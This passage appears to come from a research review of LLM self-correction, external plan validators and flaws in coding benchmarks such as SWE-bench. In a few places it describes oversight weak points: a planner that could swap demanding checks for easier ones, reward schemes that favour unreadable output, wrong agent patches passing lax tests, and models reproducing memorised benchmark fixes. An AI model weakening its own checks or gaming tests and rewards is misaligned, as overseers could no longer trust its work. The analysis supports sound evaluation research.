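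This explains the collapse in the coloring loop. GPT-4 rejected nearly every good coloring it produced, kept revising, and had a worse one when the rounds ran out. For 72 of 100 correct colorings, it based an objection on a link that wasn't in the graph, typically by claiming that two points of the same color were connected.

In ordinary block-stacking, a likelihood ratio of 4.6 means that approval should raise a plan's chance of being valid from 40% to about 75%. But Valmeekam and colleagues report that GPT-4 approved 92 of its 100 final plans in the loop, and only 54 of those (59%) were valid. GPT-4 may have found its own mistakes harder to spot than constructed ones, and the loop gave it many chances on each hard problem to produce a bad plan that looked good.

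The step-by-step results for the Game of 24 are the best evidence here against the simple information argument. About a quarter of the expressions in the test were correct, so each one carried 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and its text was enough to resolve all of it. Calculated from the counts, the information in GPT-4's verdicts was about 0.31 bits when it answered quickly and about 0.72 when it worked step by step. GPT-4 judged the same expressions both times, but it did more computation when working step by step, producing about 17 times as many output tokens. In the full loop, step-by-step checking raised the success rate from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% that GPT-4 reached with a sound verifier and first-error feedback.

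It didn't help everywhere. The ratio for blocks doubled, but the loop solved 53% of the problems instead of 55%. For coloring, the ratio rose to 3.7 but the loop solved none of the problems, which is hard to explain. GPT-4 solved 16 of them on its first attempt and accepted 40% of correct colorings in the separate test, so it should have accepted about six of those solutions. Its verdicts in the loop must have differed from those in the test.

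### Right answers that a second look spoils

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term *intrinsic self-correction*. Earlier papers had reported large gains from asking models to review their answers. Huang and colleagues noticed that some of these experiments used the correct answer to decide when to stop. The model therefore revised only wrong answers and could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Stechly and colleagues point out that even a very simple program would eventually succeed on a multiple-choice test this way, by never repeating a rejected choice.

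Huang and colleagues tested the procedure with and without this help on grade-school math (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA). The model answered, criticized its answer and then answered again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised only when wrong | One self-review | Two self-reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
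| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The worst result, a fall of nearly 38 points, seems to come from the request itself. The wrong options on CommonSenseQA often look relevant, and a model told that its answer might have serious problems tends to pick another one. The wording of the request matters too. On GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 88% with the default wording, but only to 91%, a difference of one question out of 200, when asked to verify its answer and explain. Llama 2's accuracy fell sharply with every wording tested.

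"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" raises two other objections that apply to later studies as well. The first is that self-review uses several model calls, so it should be compared with other methods that use the same number. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated GSM8K problems, they reached 83.0% with nine responses per problem, but a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. The second is that a weak original prompt can make self-correction look more effective than it is. In one writing task, the published self-correction method raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%, but the request for a revision explained the task better than the original prompt did. With a clearer original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

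Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the right answer in the first place. That was a reasonable challenge for the models they tested, but the Game of 24 results suggest that the first attempt may not have used enough computation.

### With and without a tool

If the information argument holds for facts about the world but not for calculation, tools should matter much more for factual questions than for arithmetic. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) comes close to testing this. In its system, a model checks its answer with a tool, writes a criticism and revises. The tool was Google search for factual questions and a code interpreter for math problems, which the model answered by writing a short program. The experiment also included versions without the tools, and the model then had to make up its own evidence for the factual questions.

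When the tested version of ChatGPT reviewed its own answers on three sets of factual questions, its score rose by an average of 6.7 percentage points with search and 1.5 without it. On three sets of math problems, its score rose by an average of 7.0 points with a code interpreter and 5.5 without. Self-review alone therefore produced less than a quarter of the gain on facts and more than three quarters of the gain on math. An older model, text-davinci-003, showed the same pattern. It gained 5.4 points on facts with search and lost 0.4 without, and it gained 7.3 points on math with the interpreter and 5.1 without.

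Most of the average math gain came from one set of problems about tables, and text-davinci-003 got worse on another set with or without the interpreter. Gou and colleagues stress that models are unreliable at checking their own work and that outside feedback is crucial, but their results support this much better for facts than for math.

### When self-review helped in 2026

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models on tasks that differ in how easily an answer can be checked. SAT, the easiest to check, asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding these values can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the formula clause by clause. The table also includes the open-ended part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which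 require expert knowledge. Each cell gives the percentage correct before and after self-review.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open-ended | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
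| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The SAT results differ strikingly from GPT-4's results on graph coloring, another problem that is hard to solve and easy to check. Self-review removed about two thirds of the SAT errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Across the tasks in BBEH, self-review also tended to help more where answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). Language models rated how easy each task was to check, so this figure is only indicative. Still, it counts against Kambhampati's view that the ease of checking shouldn't matter to a language model, at least for models this recent.

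On Humanity's Last Exam, the same procedure looks like guessing again. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 11% of the questions correctly. When it reviewed its answers, it changed more than three quarters of the correct ones to wrong ones, and the small net gain came from other questions that it happened to get right the second time. On SAT, where the review looks like real checking, the same model kept all its right answers and fixed about three quarters of its wrong ones.

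The same model also did worse after reviewing its clues in Codenames, a word-association game. It replaced its first clue about 99% of the time, whether or not anything was wrong with it.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, looked at 29 open models on three tests and found a more mixed picture. Self-review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. Zhang separates two rates. The *recovery rate* $R$ is the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and the *harm rate* $H$ is the share of right answers that it spoils. If a model starts with accuracy $A$, the change is

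$$\Delta = (1-A)\,R - A\,H.$$

When a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, reviewed its own answers on GSM8K, it corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers (the recovery rate, $R$) and changed 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones (the harm rate, $H$). Its accuracy started at 79.5% and rose 6.5 points. A model with the same two rates that started at 95% would lose 1.6 points, because it would have more right answers to get wrong and fewer wrong ones to correct. The break-even starting accuracy is $A = R/(R+H)$, or 92% for these rates. Self-review can therefore become harmful as a model improves, even if both rates stay the same. For the model to keep benefiting, its harm rate has to fall too, as it did for Gemini Pro on SAT.

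The largest gains may have come simply from giving the model another chance. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters went from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but 17.4% is a very low score. The much older Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters got 62% in Huang and colleagues' test. The prompt or the length limit may have hampered Llama 3.1's first answers. Length limits certainly interfered in other runs. About half of the first attempts by the reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached the limit before the model had finished thinking.

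Zhang also tested five ways of asking for a revision, using 11 models on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it the least, and more forceful requests to switch changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

One remedy is to review only the answers that look doubtful. Zhang trained small classifiers to pick out these answers, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters on BoolQ, reviewing every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective review raised it to 86.0%. But for a Qwen3 coding model on Corr2Cause, selective review left accuracy at 56.1%, when reviewing every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the records don't confirm that the classifiers were tested only on new questions.

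Another benchmark, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, also found that self-correction methods can improve accuracy. It tested both intrinsic methods and ones with outside feedback.

### An experiment on current models

The 2026 results show that self-review can help, but not whether it is a good use of computation. Stav and colleagues compared a model that answered once with one that also reviewed its answer. They didn't test whether spending the same number of extra tokens on a longer first attempt or a vote among several answers would have helped as much. The models that gained most were not the strongest ones, and recent reasoning models already do some checking before they answer.

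A better experiment would use two kinds of coding task. In one, the prompt would contain everything that determines whether a program is correct. In the other, each program would work on one computer and fail on another because of a hidden difference between them, such as the installed version of a library. Strong reasoning models and cheaper ones would each write the programs, rather than using constructed mistakes, because verdicts on those can be misleading.

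The researchers would give every method the same budget and compare:

- a longer first attempt
- several independent attempts with a vote
- self-review and revision
- self-review after running the program
- a sham review, in which the harness asks for a new answer at random

The model would also state its confidence, $K$, before any review. The researchers could then measure $I(C;V\mid K)$, the information the verdict adds about correctness beyond that stated confidence.

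On the hidden-difference tasks, self-review without running the program should have a likelihood ratio of 1 across each pair of computers. Any other result would mean that information had leaked into the prompt. The outcome is uncertain on the self-contained tasks. If self-review beat both the longer attempt and the vote, checking would be a distinct and useful way to use computation. If it only matched them, its benefit would come from thinking longer, which a developer could get without a separate review. If it did no better than the sham, the model would only be guessing again.

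## Whether a model that plans well still needs a separate checker

Self-review and outside checkers can catch errors only if a model's first plans are sometimes wrong. In 2023, they were usually wrong. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on several sets of planning problems and checked its plans with the validator VAL. On average, about 12% of the plans were executable and reached the goal. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34% of block-stacking problems with three to five blocks and 14% of logistics problems.

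The failed plans still had some use as starting points for LPG, a classical planner that repairs flawed plans. LPG needed fewer search steps when it started from a model's attempt than from an empty or random plan. Kambhampati and colleagues drew on these results when they wrote that language models can't plan but can help with planning.

### Models that match planning programs

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) repeated the test on much harder problems, and in 2026 they added newer models. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, 360 in all, to reduce the chance that a model had seen the answers in training. The domains include Sokoban, scheduling elevators and coordinating planetary rovers. The largest block-stacking task has 477 blocks.

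Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and a task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan. Three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. In a second round, the researchers replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

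| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks is too small to show that it is the better planner, since it made only one attempt at each. It also had different strengths. On Childsnack, which is about making sandwiches for children with allergies, it solved 44 tasks and the best planner solved 31. On the rover tasks it solved 16, and LAMA solved 34. Running all three planners on every task would have solved at least 253. But models now plan far better than GPT-3.5 did, and some of their valid plans are very long, including one from GPT-5 with 1,729 steps. A model that made one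 random mistake per thousand steps would complete a plan of that length without a mistake only about 18% of the time.

Random names did not always hide the domain from Gemini. Its reasoning shows that it consistently recognized four of the eight domains from their structure alone, for example identifying Sokoban from a grid with objects to push, and never recognized the other four. Corrêa and colleagues caution that training on similar tasks may have helped in the recognized domains. But if recognition explained most of the result, the model's score should have dropped more in the domains it didn't recognize. It dropped by a net seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognized domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

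The models also need far more computing resources to produce a plan. The planners ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Corrêa and colleagues say the models use orders of magnitude more energy. For a task that already has PDDL files, it would make sense to run the planners first and call a model only when they fail.

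### Ability and guarantee

These results show that language models can now plan in formally described tasks like these, but there is still no guarantee that a given plan is valid. That is why Corrêa and colleagues discard every plan that VAL rejects. *LeanPlan* (2026) cites their work as evidence that models now compete with classical planners, and adds that the models' plans still require external validation.

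Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks. A classical planner that runs out of time returns nothing, so its user knows it failed, but a model can return an invalid plan that looks just like its valid ones.

A better planner needs fewer attempts to produce a valid plan, but it still needs a validator. If each of a model's plans is valid with independent probability $p$, the chance that $n$ unchecked plans are all valid is $p^n$, which is 37% for a 99% reliable model and 100 plans. With a sound validator, every plan that reaches execution is valid under the specification, whatever $p$ is. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) makes the same point about a robot that stacks blocks. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of attempts needed is $1/p$, or about eight at 12% and one and a half at 68%, Gemini's success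 rate.

One might still hope to learn where a strong model is reliable and skip the check there. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, give a reason for caution. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on block problems built so that they could calculate the length of the shortest plan. If goal block $b$ has $d(b)$ blocks on top of it and there are $g$ goal blocks, the shortest plan has

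$$C = \sum_{b} 2\,d(b) + 2(g-1)$$

steps. It takes two actions to move each covering block to the table and two to place each goal block after the first. With three goal blocks under four, two and five others, that makes 26 steps.

Gemini found shortest plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks, while the classical planners could not get past about 25. The planner that guarantees shortest plans had only 60 seconds per problem, however. As problems grew, Gemini entered what Bohnet and colleagues call a "zone of instability", where it solved some very large problems and failed on others of similar size, so success on one problem was weak evidence about the next. Many of its valid plans must also have been longer than necessary, because it solved about 58% of the problems in this set but only 21% optimally. Bohnet and colleagues report these figures even though they describe the successful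 plans as optimal.

In *LeanPlan*, the model writes a heuristic instead of a plan. The heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal, and the model also writes a machine-checked proof that the estimate is never too high. A standard search that uses such a heuristic is guaranteed to return a shortest plan.

When a formal domain already exists, leaving out VAL saves almost nothing, because validating a plan takes so little computation compared with generating it. Most of the effort goes into writing the domain. For tasks that don't have one, the choice is harder and depends more on how often the model is right unaided.

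### Where planning still breaks down

Many 2026 reports of planning failures describe models that were already old. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested only Qwen 2.5-72B and found that replacing all the names in 40 small block problems cut its share of valid plans from 67.5% to 40%. The same kind of change reduced the number of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved by less than 6%, so the weakness remains but has become much smaller.

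Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each, none of them trained to reason. The best setup solved 78% of solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan first but only 40% when it acted step by step. Acting step by step shouldn't have made the tasks harder, since an agent could always write the plan first and then carry it out. The agents looked at the current state before only 7% of their actions, and most failures came from an action whose preconditions didn't hold. Models trained to reason may behave differently.

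Impossible tasks are a more persistent problem. The same models recognized that no plan existed in only 32 of 360 attempts at unsolvable tasks. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested the newer GPT-5.4 on 28 mazes with no route to the exit. Without reasoning, the model wrongly reported a route in 25 of them, and with a medium amount of reasoning, it did so in six. A validator can reject a false route, but that doesn't show that no route exists.

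Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They gave open models 1,040 questions about planning problems and fitted statistical models to the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two separate abilities explained the pattern best. Larger models and those that reasoned longer were better at working out which actions are legal and what those actions change, but hardly better at working out which states the agent can ever reach, which is the ability needed to recognize an impossible goal. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, and they note that stronger proprietary models might differ.

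Even recent models find it hard to meet many requirements at once. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 30 kinds of realistic planning, such as staff scheduling and emergency response, and each task comes with a checklist. The strongest models tested solved only a limited share of the tasks, and models struggled to produce complete solutions when the requirements affected one another. In *AgentFloor* (2026), GPT-5 passed only 10% of tasks that required it to respect a set of constraints over 8 to 12 tool calls.

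GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in these studies, averaged 49.8% on the spatial planning puzzles in *MindTopo* (2026). On the easy ones, it averaged 81.9%, while people scored 99.9%. Parity on PDDL tasks therefore doesn't carry over to every kind of planning.

### A model plans and a fixed validator accepts

Developers who keep a checker have to decide who controls it. In the LLM-Modulo loop, the model proposes plans and an external validator, VAL, decides whether to accept them. Whoever writes the domain file defines success, and the model can't change that definition during a run. If the model wrongly believes that the robot hand can lift a block with another on top, VAL rejects the plan and the model has to try again.

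A misunderstanding gets past the checker only if the domain file contains the same error, as when the file left out that a block was too heavy for the hand. The person who owns the file can fix the omission once, and the correction then applies to every later plan. A safety filter that adjusts the robot's actions as it moves has a similar limit. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* notes that such a filter blocks only violations that its own model of the system can predict.

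The validator is also software, so it could have bugs. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* describes earlier work by Abdulaziz and Lammich, who formalized part of PDDL in a proof assistant and derived a validator that is proven correct.

A second copy of the model doesn't provide the same protection. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues added a critic that reviewed each proposed action using the agent's own model and history. Illegal actions ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it. The critic also used up allowed steps, so 15% of attempts ran out of steps, compared with 0.6% without it. If the agent had lost track of where a block was, the critic had no other information to check against. The researchers recommend a sound validator that intercepts illegal actions, though they leave open whether the agents would recover after a rejection.

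In *PDDLCoder* (2026), a model also writes the domain file. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, the system produced applicable plans for 89.6% of its problems. Weaker models failed much earlier in the process, and Llama 4 Scout wrote PDDL without syntax errors only 6.6% of the time. A parser reports syntax errors, but a well-formed rule that is wrong is more dangerous because the plan and the check both rely on it, so the check can miss the mistake.

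Huang and colleagues asked a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs that listed the reachable states of a problem. The list was right for only 325 of the 1,040 questions, and the model answered all 325 correctly. On two kinds of question about reachability and necessary steps, most failures came from programs that described the problem wrongly or searched it badly. On one set of questions, the model scored 35% with its own program, 57% by reasoning in words, and 70% when given a complete and correct list from outside.

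### The planner writes the checks

Most tasks that people give to agents have no domain file. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore have the planning model write the checks before it delegates any work. Other designs give that job to a separate test-writing agent. In their system, VeriMAP, a run goes as follows:

1. The planner, GPT-4.1 in the main experiments, splits the task into subtasks and specifies the name and format of each output.
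2. For each subtask, it writes checks. Some are short Python programs, and others are instructions for a model judge.
3. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, carries out the subtask. It sees its instructions and the earlier results it needs, but not the original task.
4. The output must pass every check. If it fails one, the cheaper model receives the error and tries again, up to three times.
5. If it still fails, the planner reads the record and writes a new plan, for up to five rounds.

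The planner has no access to the benchmark's own tests. The table compares VeriMAP to GPT-4.1 working alone with tools, and to a similar team whose verifier judges each output against the subtask's instructions rather than against checks written in advance. All figures are percentages of tasks.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 alone | Team with general verifier | VeriMAP | VeriMAP wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
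| MultiHopRAG (questions over several documents) | 68.4 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 21.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.9 | 2.1 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.5 | 28.4 | 40.5 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 91.8 | 87.0 | 93.6 | 6.4 |
| Olympiads (contest math) | 40.8 | 29.0 | 41.2 | 55.4 |

Writing specific checks in advance worked much better than general judging on the two hardest benchmarks, with gains of about 12 percentage points. VeriMAP's advantage over GPT-4.1 alone was much smaller on contest math, at 0.4 points. Results with other planners were mixed. With OpenAI's o3 as planner, VeriMAP scored 68.4% on contest math, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone, but it did worse than o3 alone on HumanEval. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, it scored 64.6% on the document questions, compared with 84.4% for Claude alone.

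One contest problem shows what a good check can do. It asks for a value of $x$ that never solves

$$(1+a)x^4 + x^3 - (3a+2)x^2 - 4a = 0$$

for any real $a$. Collecting the terms in $a$ gives the factor $x^4 - 3x^2 - 4$, which is zero at $x = 2$ and $x = -2$. GPT-4o-mini concluded that both values were answers, and the general verifier agreed. VeriMAP's planner had written a program that put each candidate back into the original equation. At $x = 2$ the left side is 16 whatever $a$ is, so 2 is never a solution. At $x = -2$ it is always 0, so −2 is always a solution. The check rejected −2, and the next attempt gave the right answer.

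The error rates in the last column of the table appear to be shares of all tasks. If so, VeriMAP's checks accepted all of its wrong answers on GSM8K and about 94% of those on contest math. This is partly expected, because the system retries whatever its checks reject, which leaves the errors they missed. Still, the checks gave little warning of the errors that remained. The code checks caught more, accepting about 39% of the wrong programs on BigCodeBench-Hard, but they also rejected about half of the correct ones.

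In this arrangement, the planning model defines success and can change the definition every time it replans. This helps when a check was wrong, but the planner can also replace a demanding check with an easier one after repeated failures, and nothing in the procedure prevents this.

The system is good at catching mistakes by the cheaper model that does the work, but it is poorly placed to catch the planner's own misunderstandings. If the planner misreads a request for a three-day trip as a two-day trip, it will ask for a two-day itinerary and check that the result covers two days. The cheaper model can't catch the error because it never receives the original request. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker planner may write worse checks. A person could reduce this risk by approving the checks against the original request before work starts.

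### Validated plans as training data

Developers can also use a validator's verdicts to train the planner. Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, had Qwen3-14B revise plans for 32 block problems after the situation changed partway through. With reasoning on and up to eight attempts per problem, the model produced valid plans for 24. Salas then trained the same model on those 24 plans to answer without reasoning first.

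On 80 new problems, the number of plans that VAL accepted rose from 1 to 57. The original model with reasoning produced 30 accepted plans and took about 56 times as long. Salas repeated the training with eight new random seeds and tested each model three times. The scores ranged from 45 to 70 out of 80, while the untrained model scored 1 every time. The effect is therefore reliable for these 24 plans and this kind of problem, which involves only five or six blocks.

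It is less clear how much VAL's selection contributed. Salas also trained versions on plans that the model had chosen itself, of which 20 out of 24 were valid, and on plans chosen only for correct formatting, of which 15 were valid. In the first comparison, the version trained on VAL's selection solved 102 of 160 problems, compared with 69 for the model's own selection and 55 for the formatting-only selection. But across eight further seeds, VAL's selection gave clearly better results than the model's own in two cases, clearly worse results in one, and no clear difference in five. Models can evidently learn from examples that include some bad ones, as the earlier experiments with flipped labels showed.

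A trained planner can also fail outside the domains it was trained on. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on solved problems from ten domains. It produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains and for none of the 500 problems in two others. Using VAL's validity checks as a reward made the model learn faster, but it still solved nothing in the unfamiliar domains. Zhao and colleagues' reinforcement learning, on a much wider range of tasks, did improve results on travel benchmarks that the training didn't include.

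In training, whoever writes the domain file still defines what counts as a valid plan, but someone also has to turn the checker's verdicts into rewards. Belcamino and colleagues gave 1 point for a valid plan, 0.1 for a legal plan that missed the goal, −0.1 for a plan with an illegal action and 0 for an unreadable one. A model could therefore score higher by writing something unreadable than by writing a plan with one illegal step. The small reward for legal plans that miss the goal could also encourage a model to favor cautious plans.

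The definition of success is harder to change once training has built it into a model. If someone adds a weight limit to the domain file, VAL enforces it on the next plan. The trained model will keep proposing plans that ignore the limit until developers retrain it or the prompt overrides what it learned. If the limit was missing from the start, every training example that lifted the heavy block counted as a success, so training may have weakened whatever tendency the model had to question the lift. Salas still uses VAL to decide which plans to accept after training. This catches the 23 of 80 plans that still broke the rules, but it can't catch violations of a rule missing from the domain file.

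## What passing a test suite shows, and what repeated attempts do to it

Ordinary software rarely comes with anything like the domain files that VAL uses, so most coding agents depend on tests.

### What a pass on SWE-bench rules out

SWE-bench's two groups of hidden tests catch most patches that leave the reported bug in place or break a well-tested feature. But the developers wrote these tests to confirm their own fix and had little reason to think about how someone else's patch might go wrong, so a wrong patch may pass. Some of the tests also reject correct patches. Passing is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a patch to be correct, although it is usually described as necessary.

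SWE-bench Verified was meant to be a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people labeling each one, and they flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The standard questions covered whether the task description was clear and whether the tests were too strict, but developers could report that a test was too easy to pass only in a free-text field. The screening therefore did much more to remove overly strict tests than lax ones.

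### Wrong patches that pass

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, looked for lax test suites by having GPT-4o write additional tests. The model picks the files, functions and lines where a new test belongs, then writes it. The system runs the test on the developers' fix and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. Both are supposed to solve the same issue, so any difference in the results is suspicious. Two of the researchers then read the code to decide whether the original tests were at fault.

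One task concerns seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. Its curve-fitting function had to handle missing values in the lists `x` and `y`, but the developers' test only covered the case where both lists had them. An agent from IBM removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the remaining lengths differed. This passed the original test, but it fails when only `x` has a missing value.

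The new tests showed that 26 of the 500 Verified tasks had insufficient tests. Of the 584 passing patches agents had submitted for those tasks, 92 were wrong.

A separate fault was in SWE-bench's parser, which searches the test log for certain patterns to find out which tests passed. It made mistakes when a log entry ran over two lines. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. Fixing the parser corrected the test lists of 271 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches. Some of these were also found through the other fault, and the two together exposed 169 wrong patches.

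These corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0% and one called devlo had 54.2%, but afterwards both had 53.6%. The 169 patches average fewer than four per agent, or about three quarters of a percentage point, so the ranks changed mostly because the scores were so close together.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of them, while the paper's new tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%.

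In this system, GPT-5 first writes tests from the issue, the developers' fix and the developers' tests. A program then traces which lines of code affect the changed lines or depend on them, and GPT-5 writes tests for any of those lines that the existing tests don't run. Next, GPT-5 writes subtly wrong patches that still pass the test suite, and adds tests that catch them. Three models vote on whether each of these patches is wrong, so that the new tests don't reject harmless variations.

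In one Django task, the agent has to change how Django passes a database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program. The password goes into an environment variable, which Python requires to be text, so the developers' fix converts it to text first. Twenty-five agent patches left out the conversion but passed because the original test tried only text passwords. With these patches, anyone whose settings gave the password as a number would get an error. The issue, as the paper summarizes it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a lenient reviewer might consider support for them an unwritten requirement and not call the error a bug.

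Most of the errors seem less debatable than that. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors. Another 35 fixed the main case but missed other cases.

With the stronger tests, the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place, and agents lost 14.6 points on average. The average loss was 16.5 points on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, the harder successor, so a hard benchmark can evidently still have weak tests.

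New tests can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected theirs and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had tests that required details of the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before reporting the results above. Excluding those 53 tasks instead gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. If the inspection caught most of the overly strict tests, between 15% and 20% of these passes were probably wrong.

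The elaborate method may not have been needed. UTBoost's tests caught wrong patches on 10 tasks, while GPT-5's first batch of tests caught them on 190. That number rose to 198 after the line tracing and 251 after the attacks. Most of the improvement over UTBoost probably came from using a stronger model and showing it the correct fix.

### Correct patches that fail

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

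- 35.5% had tests that demanded a particular implementation. One set of tests for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, imports a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a working solution that calls the function anything else crashes the tests.
- 18.8% had tests for things that the description left out. The developers of sympy, an algebra library, had fixed three problems in one change, and the task describes only one of them. The tests cover all three.
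- 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model often failed them, so they were not a random sample. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks, which means at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty in ways that mostly penalize correct work.

Faulty tests also change what a high score means. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. Gemini 3 Flash also reproduced the developers' fix for the username bug from the start of this report, including the new pattern and the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier. When a model has seen the answer, a pass is still evidence that the patch works, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could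 fix a new bug.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, confirmed 200 of them as broken, and engineers working separately confirmed 249. Most categories of defect concern overly strict tests or poor descriptions, but the engineers also named lax tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. The agents' figure was 4.1%, so they may be worse at noticing what a test leaves out.

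Another full audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

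A project's maintainers may reject a patch even if it does what the issue asks. METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, studied this in March 2026 by having four active open-source maintainers review 296 patches that AI agents had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

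METR's main comparison covers patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. METR counted failing patches as rejected without sending them for review. It lists 265 passing patches, so the other 31 reviewed patches appear to come from a separate check of that assumption. In that check, the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only 1 of 27 issues. This error rate looks far lower than the one in OpenAI's audit, but METR's sample was small and not random, and OpenAI had deliberately picked tasks that models kept failing.

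The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of the old code, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. They didn't see their usual automatic test and style reports, though METR told them the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents.
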